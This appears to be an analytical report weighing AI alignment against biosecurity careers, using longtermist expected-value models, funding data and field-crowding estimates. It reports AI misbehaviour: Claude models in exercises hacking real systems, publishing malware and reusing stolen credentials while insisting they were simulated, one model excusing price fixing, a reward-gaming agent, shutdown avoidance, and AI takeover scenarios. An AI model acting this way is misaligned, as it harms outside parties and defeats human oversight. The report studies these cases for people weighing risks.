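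One reason to expect this is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but most of the examples involve simple systems with crude goals, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, explaining that its goal was to save lives without causing needless harm.

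Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, an agent does better under most ways of assigning rewards if it keeps more options open. A switched-off system has no options left, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also adds a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. If the theorem predicted behaviour, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will resist being switched off.

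His last objection is that developers don't choose rewards at random. A decent person would rob an old woman instead of helping her if the values they give to those two acts were swapped, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become a robber. Similarly, training may make good values much more probable than a count of all possible values implies.

These are good objections to the idea that catastrophic power-seeking follows from intelligence and almost any goal. They don't show that such power-seeking is improbable, and Thorstad gives no probability. If these objections lowered the illustrative 5% chance of an AI catastrophe to 0.5%, AI would still be more than three times as likely as pandemics to cause a permanent loss. The two risks would be equal only if the chance of an AI catastrophe fell to 0.15%. Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk strengthen the case for work on poverty,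 global health and climate change.

### What models have done

Ord agreed in his 2024 talk that language models have learned a great deal about human values. He concluded that the challenge had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care.

Recent evidence supports him. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

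Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete its task. In an earlier business exercise, another model, Claude Fable 5, called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it. GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer research is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable model would do during a long task.

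But these models were not seeking power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The incidents make serious AI accidents more plausible, especially since nothing in Anthropic's pre-release checks had indicated behaviour this bad. They are a reason to doubt very low estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a catastrophe would be permanent, and the estimated chance of permanence accounts for most of alignment's advantage in the illustration.

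### What biosecurity programmes do

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, estimates a 1–3% chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a four-part plan that his team believes could cut the risk by at least half. The plan consists of protective equipment, cleaner air in buildings, early detection and faster development of medical treatments. The programme has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and expects to spend hundreds of millions more.

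Much of the plan is low-tech. Masks and filters work against a wide range of airborne germs, so nobody has to predict which one will cause the next pandemic. They are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until vaccines or treatments are ready.

The plan's supporters favor the elastomeric respirator over other equipment. It is a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters, and a good one lets through about a hundredth of the particles in the air. If two people both wear one, the protection multiplies, so only about one particle in ten thousand gets from one to the other. These masks now cost roughly $20–80 each, but mass production might bring that down to $5–10. At that price, one for every American would cost $1.7–3.4 billion, or $85–170 million a year over a twenty-year shelf life. Distribution, spare filters and teaching people to wear the masks properly would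 cost extra.

Engineers can make air cleaner by improving ventilation and filtration or installing ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. Ord notes that COVID-19 spread little on planes, partly because they filter their air so well. Equipping a country's offices, schools and hospitals would take much longer than stockpiling masks and would require continued spending on electricity and maintenance. But the equipment would also prevent ordinary colds and flu, a benefit that doesn't depend on V.

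Laboratories can look for outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients, sewers or airport air systems. An unfamiliar sequence whose abundance keeps doubling may reveal an outbreak before anyone has symptoms. The main expense is running the monitoring network every year, including the many in which it finds nothing.

Whether such a programme is good value for a longtermist depends heavily on the estimate of extinction risk. Suppose it costs $10 billion in all, an invented figure, and halves the risk from engineered pandemics.

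| Risk of permanent loss | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Snyder-Beattie's upper figure) | 150 | $67 million |
| 1% (his lower figure) | 50 | $200 million |
| 0.09% (the illustration) | 4.5 | $2.2 billion |
| 0.01% (superforecasters in 2022) | 0.5 | $20 billion |

The first two prices are comparable to the better estimates for AI safety. The last is far above NunoSempere's upper limit of $3 billion.

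### Whether AI comes first

Some longtermists think AI deserves priority whatever the size of each risk, because advanced AI will arrive first and affect all the other risks. An aligned superintelligence could invent vaccines, watch for outbreaks and help govern dangerous technology. If a misaligned one took over, earlier progress on pandemics would matter little. On this view, biosecurity would matter mainly in the years before superintelligence. Clancy also considers whether advanced AI could end the threat of biological weapons.

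If this is right, it greatly strengthens the case for alignment. If the illustrative 0.09% risk of permanent loss from pandemics were spread evenly over a century, and AI ended the threat in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, only about twelve years of that risk would remain, or 0.011%. The risk from AI would then be about 280 times as large.

But the risk from pandemics probably isn't spread evenly. AI could make biological attacks easier years before it makes them preventable. A 2022 version of the argument placed nearly all the extinction risk from pandemics in the second half of the century, whereas the people Axios spoke to fear a pandemic much sooner. If AI raised the annual risk fivefold until 2038, the increase experts once forecast for smaller epidemics, the remaining risk would be 0.054% and the ratio would fall to about 56. That still favours AI alignment by a wide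 margin, but is much closer to the original 33.

A pandemic could also do lasting damage without ending civilisation. If it struck while companies were building the first superintelligence, governments might be too weak or distracted to supervise them, or rival countries might trust each other less. Part of the pandemic's lasting damage would then be a higher risk from AI.

Aligned AI also might not be used for defence. Alignment makes a system do what its developers and users intend, and some users may intend harm. Preventing misuse requires safeguards, which an AI company could neglect even if its models were perfectly aligned. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts thought that widespread AI help for non-experts could raise the annual risk of a large epidemic to 1.25%. They thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would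 together bring it back down to 0.4%.

Good technology doesn't guarantee good defences either. Scientists produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, although experts had expected it to take at least two. Even so, Ord found British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic disappointingly low. An AI could quickly design a better air filter, but people would still have to pay for and install millions of them. People who do that work now also make it easier for a future AI to help.

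Biological defences could also reduce the risk from AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament listed biological weapons among the means a hostile AI might use. If a third of the illustrative 3% risk of permanent loss from AI involves a pandemic, and masks, clean air and detection would stop half of those pandemics, these defences would lower the risk from AI by up to 0.5 percentage points. Halving the risk from human-made pandemics would remove 0.045 points.

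The real benefit would be smaller, because an AI capable of taking over would probably look for another way to do so. If it found one nine times out of ten, the defences would lower AI risk by 0.05 points. Even that reduction would slightly more than double the long-term value of the biosecurity work, so a comparison that counts only the human attackers it stops could leave out half of its value.

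## Whether alignment protects humanity's survival or decides who shapes the future

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave other star systems unsettled, at least for a long time, while an AI that had taken control would probably settle them itself. This report has so far counted both outcomes as the loss of V, but the choice between alignment and biosecurity depends partly on how good the AI's civilisation would be, and on whether anyone would replace humanity after a pandemic.

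### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that a decade ago, people who cared about the universe trillions of years from now mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Many of them now work on dangers they don't expect to cause extinction, such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. This shift puzzled her because extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most actions fade with time.

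She found three developments that might justify the change. Alignment looks more promising than it did, since language models can infer what people want from short, vague instructions. Even their misbehaviour usually makes sense to humans, as when a model cheats to finish a task. AI has advanced continuously and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control superintelligence but may not give governments time to respond. The US federal government has opposed safety legislation and shown less respect for the separation of powers.

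The change could also have causes that don't justify it. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the danger of power-hungry people vivid. Many newer allies in AI safety also find a dictatorship more believable than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it. Hutchinson decided to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight, but worried that she was partly copying other people's views.

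MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with results from a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. The governance of the world after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making. Biorisk came fifth, ahead of AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate) and space governance.

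Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative. A single survey also can't show change over time. Because the question was about where to place one person, a high rank may mean that an area is short of people, not that it is the largest problem. MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled power grabs.

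### What happens after a takeover

MacAskill also argued that AI safety affects who guides the future but has little effect on the risk of extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists, because in essentially every scenario where AI disempowers humanity, "AI still takes to the stars." He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He accepted that nobody could predict whether some of these value-changing events would be good or bad.

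One commenter asked whether the 1% allowed for mirror life, which someone might create before AGI arrives. Mirror life means synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and it might infect animals and plants as well as people. The commenter added that 75 years is long enough to invent other technologies that make destroying the world much easier.

Others disputed MacAskill's claim that the human species would survive most takeovers. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. MacAskill replied that if AI disempowered humanity, he would put the chance of humans surviving beyond 2100 above 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He argued that civilisation today uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so some people would survive if even a few AIs cared slightly about keeping them alive,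 whether from concern, nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise to human allies.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses similar reasoning but reaches a more pessimistic estimate. It guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone and kill about half of all people on average. Sparing humanity would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. But an AI might kill a great many people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and AIs racing one another might not accept even a short delay.

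A commenter on the notes put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably have prevented the takeover. The forum user Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

The difference between these estimates matters a great deal to people alive today, but much less to the value of the far future. If humans survive with a billionth of the available resources, that value depends almost entirely on what the AI does with the rest. Redwood Research expects the result to be much less good even if nobody dies.

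### The share of the future that each catastrophe destroys

To compare catastrophes that leave different futures behind, let w be the share of V that an event destroys. Let Δ now be the change in the chance of that event, which is an AI takeover for alignment and human extinction for biosecurity. The long-term value of each career is then

> w × Δ × V

V still cancels, so the career with the larger wΔ ranks higher.

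If a future run by misaligned AI is worth a fraction a of V, a takeover destroys a fraction 1 − a of V. If another civilisation has a chance q of replacing humanity after extinction, and would do as much good, extinction destroys only a fraction 1 − q of V in expectation.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) estimates both parts of q. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology in that time if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both figures are 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. That makes q 75%, so preventing human extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace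 us.

The table shows how many times as valuable alignment is as biosecurity when both have the same Δ.

| Value of a future run by misaligned AI | No chance of replacement | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25V | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5V | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9V | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two careers are equally valuable when a equals q. In the top right corner, an AI takeover would be much worse than extinction, because a worthless AI civilisation would fill space that another species or aliens could have used well. Alignment is therefore four times as valuable as the other career there.

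The possibility of replacement can reverse the ranking of two careers when their Δs differ. Suppose a biosecurity career lowers the chance of extinction by three in ten million, and an alignment career lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten million. If nobody could replace humanity, the biosecurity career is at least three times as valuable, unless the AI's civilisation would have negative value. If the chance of replacement is 75%, biosecurity's wΔ falls to 0.75 in ten million, and the alignment career is better if the AI's future is worth less than 0.25V.

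Large differences in risk are harder to outweigh. Suppose a takeover is 33 times as likely as extinction by pandemic, in line with the earlier illustration of permanent loss, and a career in either field removes the same fraction of the risk it addresses. Even with no chance of replacement, alignment ranks higher unless the AI's future is worth more than 97% of V. If a takeover is only three times as likely, which is closer to Ord's estimates, the threshold is 67%.

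The chance of replacement also affects which pandemics matter most. If mirror life killed every animal that might have evolved in our place, only aliens could replace us, and our extinction would destroy 50% of V instead of 25%. Preventing such a catastrophe would be worth twice as much as preventing an equally likely pandemic that drove only humans extinct.

This assumes that a replacement would be about as good as humanity. If it would be much better, w is negative and preventing extinction does harm in the long run. MacAskill suspects that most readers expect replacements to be worse, which would raise w again.

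### How good a future run by AI would be

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that alignment work isn't obviously good by total utilitarian standards and is plausibly neutral, which would mean that a is close to 1. The post grants that alignment could be clearly beneficial if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, because a universe of unconscious machines would contain no happiness. But it says that supporters of alignment have to show that alignment would have this effect rather than assume it.

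In one forum debate, a participant guessed that misaligned AIs would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. The participant had spent about a day on the question and had low confidence in the answers. Someone who thought AI takeover less bad still put the figure for unaligned AI at about 15% if it arrived right away. If we use the first participant's figures and assume that another species from Earth would do as well as aliens, a takeover would destroy 70–90% of V. Extinction would destroy 33–63%, given a 75% chance that humanity is replaced. Preventing a takeover would then be 1.1 to 2.8 times as valuable as preventing an equally likely extinction.

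Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a misaligned AI with a person who uses AI to seize control. Its author expects AI systems to have better values than the average human, by human standards, but is much less certain about AI values than human ones. A takeover is evidence that whoever took over has unusually bad values. Because AI values could vary more widely than human ones, the AIs that take over might still have worse values than the people who do.

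A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* said people tend to ask what it would take for the future to go really well, and the answer usually involves human control. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment should ask how good the average future under human control would be. The commenter wasn't confident that it would be good, even under US government control.

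Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if humanity might end up under a dictator anyway. To use invented figures, suppose a future in which people share power is worth 1, one ruled by a dictator 0, and one run by misaligned AI 0.2. If keeping human control of AI still leaves a 30% chance of dictatorship, a human-controlled future has an expected value of 0.7. Preventing a takeover then gains 0.5, compared with 0.8 if there were no danger of dictatorship.

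Lucas Tucker, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, asked whether MacAskill's view made AI safety more about empowering the right people than about aligning the technology. On the same figures, and with a 10% chance of takeover, removing that chance adds 0.05 to the expected value of the future, while cutting the chance of dictatorship from 30% to 20% adds 0.09. If a dictator's future were worth 0.5, the result would favour alignment, because removing the takeover risk would add 0.065 and the same cut in the chance of dictatorship would add 0.045.

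### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) presents a general version of this comparison. It treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities:

> value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century without a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

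If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise S to 100% and the value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F to 100% and the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

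The number 36 depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range it considers reasonable.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Shortfall in flourishing ÷ loss from non-survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

F could be as low as 10% even if the future seems wonderful. People might live in peace and prosperity for millions of years and still achieve a small fraction of what they could have, for instance by misusing distant galaxies or creating digital minds and treating them badly. But someone who thinks a free and prosperous civilisation already achieves most of what is valuable should use a much higher F, and would find much less to gain.

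Alignment can be classed as work on either survival or flourishing. Forethought counts permanent disempowerment by AI as a failure to survive, but its formal definition of that failure covers only futures within 0.1 percentage points of worthless. If a human-led future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, and a misaligned AI's future is worth a fifth of that, the AI's future is worth 2% and counts as survival under the formal definition. Preventing the takeover would then be work on flourishing. Forethought says it doesn't want to make flourishing look more important just by relabelling work against AI takeover.

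The model also assumes that S and F vary independently, which may overstate the value of survival work. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The future they save therefore has an average F of only 1.9%, about a fifth of what the simple model implies. The effect could also go the other way. If computing power turns out to go much further than people expect, AI may be more dangerous and the best futures more valuable, so preventing a takeover would save an unusually good future.

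### A large problem that may be hard to solve

The factor of 36 compares the value of completely solving each problem, but nobody choosing a career can completely solve either. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising the chance of survival by one in a million adds as much value as raising F by one in eight million. We can't tell from the size of the shortfall whether one person can raise F by that much.

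Forethought calls low tractability the strongest argument against its view. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, but fair rules for dividing space, or rights for digital minds, usually need laws and perhaps treaties, and some people will oppose them out of self-interest. Many of these decisions also come later than the risk of takeover, so early work may be irrelevant, and AI systems may do most of the useful thinking.

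But Forethought points out that work on preventing AI takeover once looked hopeless too, with almost nowhere to work or donate. Years of research and new organisations made it tractable. Researchers can also start on present-day versions of later problems, such as choosing the values of current AI models or setting rules for asteroid mining. This work takes time, so the case for it is stronger if AGI is at least three years away.

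Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. It also guesses that the scale of flourishing is about 100 times greater. Taken literally, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times more promising, but Forethought claims only that the two are roughly comparable. That caution seems right, since Forethought is least sure about tractability, and a hundredfold error there would remove the whole advantage.

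Sometimes the two aims conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which terrorists could soon build weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government (0.99 × 1) and 0.95 with it (1 × 0.95). Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, people should choose the government even though it lowers the expected value of the future.

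In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, one reader objected that Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The reader thought most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the possible value, so preventing them already counts as reducing existential risk. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

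### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Hutchinson's main doubt was whether anything except preventing extinction would still matter in the far future. If effects on the quality of the future fade over time, work on flourishing achieves little.

Forethought replies that this objection also undermines alignment. If an AI civilisation would carry on after a takeover, preventing the takeover helps in the long run only if we can predict that a human civilisation would be better. Anyone who claims to predict that has little reason to insist that nobody could predict whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that a consistent sceptic would try to keep some civilisation descended from humanity alive. Alignment wouldn't serve that goal, because the AI's civilisation would be descended from humanity too, so the sceptic would have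 more reason to choose biosecurity.

The other reply is that AI could make some effects last by locking in values. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI-based institutions could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. For example, a government could put an AGI in charge of police and military robots to enforce its constitution. Rulers wouldn't need permanent power at first. Forethought suggests that a group sure of ten years in office could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more.

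Settling space might also make an early division of power permanent, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Hutchinson expected later, faster spacecraft to overtake the first ones, which would weaken the advantage of moving early. She also noted that powerful people have often lost their power because of new technology, and that AI will bring a lot of it. Forethought answers that the upheaval should end once there is little left to invent. But a reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that even an AGI would stay the same, because it would keep learning, and new evidence could change its plans or even the meaning of the concepts in which its values are expressed.

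Ben Millwood questioned whether extinction is such a special case. Preventing it this century has an enormous effect only if the time of perils ends, and people who expect it to end usually cite space settlement as the reason. Millwood argued that if spreading through space makes humanity nearly impossible to destroy, it may do the same for the ideas and social structures that settlers take with them. He accepted that it is still reasonable to think survival is more likely to last than anything else.

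Vasco Grilo raised a different problem, for work on both survival and flourishing, which is that the work may only bring forward a change that would have happened anyway. If the European Union bans battery cages for hens forever, a campaigner who helped to pass the ban still hasn't improved the lives of hens a million years from now, because the cages would have been gone by then without it. Grilo guessed that such a ban brings the change forward by three to ten years. Similarly, solving an alignment problem two years before someone else would have affects the far future only if those two years make the difference between a takeover and human control.

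## What one more person adds: crowding, tractability and personal fit

Taylor's formula gives the average contribution of people in the alignment field, but someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal contribution, which is the difference one more person makes. The commenter who raised this expected it to be smaller, because 500 people are likely to have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have. If 500 people would have a 7% chance and 1,000 would have a 10% chance, the average contribution across the thousand would be 0.01 percentage points, but the second 500 would add an average of only 0.006 points each.

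Taylor agreed and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The correction assumes that each new researcher contributes slightly less than the one before, always by the same percentage. Users set the percentage by estimating how much a field half the size would achieve. If they think it would achieve 70% as much, the next researcher contributes about 38% as much as the average researcher.

### Counting in doublings

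The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the total work done in a field, adjusted for quality, removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Headcount is a cruder measure of that work but much easier to find. Using headcount, growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 would then be about as useful as growing from 500 to 1,000, though it takes twice as many recruits.

When one person joins N others, the field grows by a factor of 1 + 1/N. The number of doublings this represents is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, which for large N is approximately

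> 1/(N ln 2), or 1.44/N

where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If R is the current risk and d is the fraction of it that each doubling removes, one more person lowers the risk by

> Δ ≈ R × d/(N ln 2)

The table applies this to two illustrative fields, with d at 5% in both.

| | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 10% | 1% |
| People in the field | 1,000 | 200 |
| Doublings that one more person adds | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |
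| Reduction in risk | 7.2 in a million | 3.6 in a million |

The risk from AI is ten times as large as the risk biosecurity addresses, but the field is five times as crowded, so an extra person in AI does only twice as much good. Personal fit, or how productive someone would be in one job compared with another, can easily outweigh that factor of two. Someone who would be three times as productive in biosecurity as in alignment should choose biosecurity, where they would lower the risk by 10.8 in a million.

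The commenter guessed that each doubling might remove 5–10% of the risk, with a result similar to Taylor's or a bit smaller. That is about right. In the illustrative version of Taylor's formula, with a risk of 2%, the average contribution was two in a million. The doubling model gives between 1.4 and 2.9 in a million.

The gap between average and marginal impact matters more when a field is expected to grow. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* suggests that 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower AI risk by one percentage point, saving 80 million people alive today in expectation, or an average of 8,000 each. If that whole reduction came from growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000, with each doubling lowering risk by the same amount, the next person to join would save about 35,000 people in expectation, and the ten-thousandth about 3,500.

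### How much a doubling achieves

A field of 1,000 people is about ten doublings of a field of one, so the 5% figure implies that those people have already cut the risk from 16.7% to 10%, or by 6.7 percentage points. NunoSempere's highest guess for technical AI safety was only 2 points, which would mean that each doubling removed about 1.8% of the risk. At that rate, one more person would lower the risk by 2.6 in a million, less than the 3.6 in the pandemic column.

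The 5% for pandemic work may also be too high, since it would mean that 200 people had already removed a third of the risk. It might still hold for the next few doublings if people spent the early ones mostly working out what to do. But nobody has measured d for either field, and it affects the answer exactly as much as the size of the risk does.

Pandemics may have a higher d. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that biosecurity specialists disagree less about what to do, and that several concrete measures are very likely to help. AI safety has competing schools of thought that agree on little. Snyder-Beattie's team believes its four-part plan would halve the biological risk. If it did, and carrying it out took three doublings of the field, from 200 people to 1,600, each doubling would remove about 21% of the remaining risk. One more person would then lower the risk by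 15 in a million, twice as much as in AI. However, this relies on the team's estimate of its own plan, and much of the work depends on governments buying equipment, which extra staff can't guarantee.

### Who is in each field

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. A grantmaker more recently counted about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential risk from biology, a seventh as many.

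Funding follows a similar split. In 2024, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, put 18.4% of its grant money into risks from advanced AI and 4.0% into biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, by one outside estimate from its database. Another 15.7% went to building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks in general, perhaps half of it for AI. The AI and biosecurity budgets have both grown fast since then. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical safety, security and field-building.

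| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million to the AI work, as much as in all of 2025. Other donors are also increasing their giving. The funders listed in *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, although the list double-counts some money because funders also give to one another.

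These figures make biosecurity look much more neglected than AI safety, yet 80,000 Hours considers it less neglected. The disagreement is about whom to count. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* notes that many thousands of people already work on pandemics in general. The world spent about $130 billion on preventing and limiting outbreaks in 2024, but most of that would do little against a new engineered disease. For example, it pays for vaccines against known diseases, or defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis weighted the money by its relevance and put spending on catastrophic biological risks at $1–10 billion. 80,000 Hours says spending on the most effective measures against the worst pandemics is probably below $100 million.

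The count of people needs the same weighting. If 42,000 people in the wider field each do 2% as much about the worst pandemics as a dedicated specialist, they are equivalent to 840 specialists, which raises the total from 160 to 1,000. The next table shows how many times as much good an extra person does in AI safety as in biosecurity, assuming 1,100 people in AI safety and the same d in both fields.

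| Risk from AI and from pandemics | 160 in biosecurity | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 3% (Ord) | 0.5 | 3 | 30 |
| 10% and 1% (the example above) | 1.5 | 9 | 91 |
| 3% and 0.09% (the earlier illustration of permanent loss) | 4.8 | 30 | 303 |

The last column is too favourable to AI because it implies the equivalent of 10,000 full-time specialists in engineered pandemics, while the first is too favourable to biosecurity because it counts none of the rest of public health. The table also relies on a count of 1,100 people in AI safety, which leaves out many academics who study safety outside safety organisations. AI safety papers grew from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of 954 such papers from 2026, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. If the true number of people in AI safety is 2,200, every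 figure in the table halves.

Crowding also varies within each field. Only about ten people work full time on policy to prevent mirror life, so one more adds 0.14 doublings, about a hundred times as many as someone who joins a group of 1,000. In AI, about 1,000 people work on alignment and control but only tens on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power, according to 80,000 Hours. A small area usually covers only part of the total risk, so the extra doublings apply to a smaller R. Still, choosing a neglected problem within a field may matter as much as choosing the field.

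### When people are not interchangeable

The doubling model assumes that all workers contribute equally, but a few researchers may produce most of a field's results. Suppose 5% of AI safety researchers produce 80% of the value. Each of them contributes 16 times the average, and everyone else about a fifth of it. Taylor argued that newcomers who know nothing about their ability should expect to contribute the average, since they might be among the 5%. A commenter replied that people can often make a reasonable guess about their ability. Someone who has published research and can get into a top PhD programme has better prospects than someone without that background.

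A person's expected contribution depends heavily on their estimated chance of joining the top group. It is 3.4 times the average with a 20% chance and 0.37 times the average with a 1% chance. This ninefold gap between two people entering the same field is larger than most of the gaps between fields in the first column of the table.

People who can't tell how good they would be at a kind of work can try it. Suppose someone would certainly contribute 1.2 units in biosecurity. In alignment, they have a 5% chance of contributing 16 units and otherwise contribute 0.21, for an average of 1, so biosecurity looks better. But if a few months of alignment research would reveal how much they would contribute, they could try it and switch if it went badly, for an expected 1.9 units minus the work they would forgo during the trial. Real trials are less conclusive, and some good researchers take much longer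 than a few months to recognise.

Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would have done the job anyway. If a team's second choice is 90% as good as the person it hires, the team gains only a tenth of that person's work by hiring them. But the field gains nearly a whole worker if the second choice then fills a post that would have stayed empty, and very little if they leave for banking.

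Taylor thought replaceability mattered less in alignment than in most fields because alignment had so much room to grow. Coefficient Giving now reports more promising projects than people to work on them, in both AI safety and biosecurity, and says that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. A funder that wants applicants has a reason to say this, but Coefficient Giving has also encouraged grantees to submit larger plans and pay higher salaries, which is consistent with the claim. When funding is growing several times over in two years, workers are likely to be scarcer than donors.

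A worker's value can also rise as a field grows. One commenter thought it almost impossible to write a formula for how results depend on the number of people, because each extra person might sometimes add more than the last. A researcher a hundred times better than everyone else could still have no hope of solving alignment alone, while an organisation might manage it. A network for detecting new pathogens also needs people to collect samples, run the sequencing and analyse the data, and it achieves little until it has all of them. Joining such a team adds far more than 1.44/N doublings if the new person completes it, but nothing if the team never reaches a useful size.

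### If AI does the research

If AI systems also came to do as much safety research as 9,000 people, a human who joined the existing 1,000 would be one worker among 10,000, and would lower the risk by 0.72 in a million instead of 7.2. But this assumes that the AI systems would get as much done without the extra person. If each human can direct nine AI workers that would otherwise be idle, the newcomer adds ten workers' worth of labour, and the reduction is again 7.2 in a million.

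Which view is closer to the truth depends on what limits progress. If the limit is computing power, a donor or an employee who secures more of it may do more good than another researcher. If the limit is the ability to choose good questions and check the answers, skilled people remain valuable. Epoch AI's experiments on inventing training methods suggest that people are still needed for this. Biosecurity work such as stockpiling masks and refitting buildings involves a lot of physical work and negotiation, which AI will probably take over later than coding. That gives biosecurity some advantage for people who expect to work for decades, unless a catastrophe or a successful AI transition makes their plans irrelevant first.

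### Work that makes things worse

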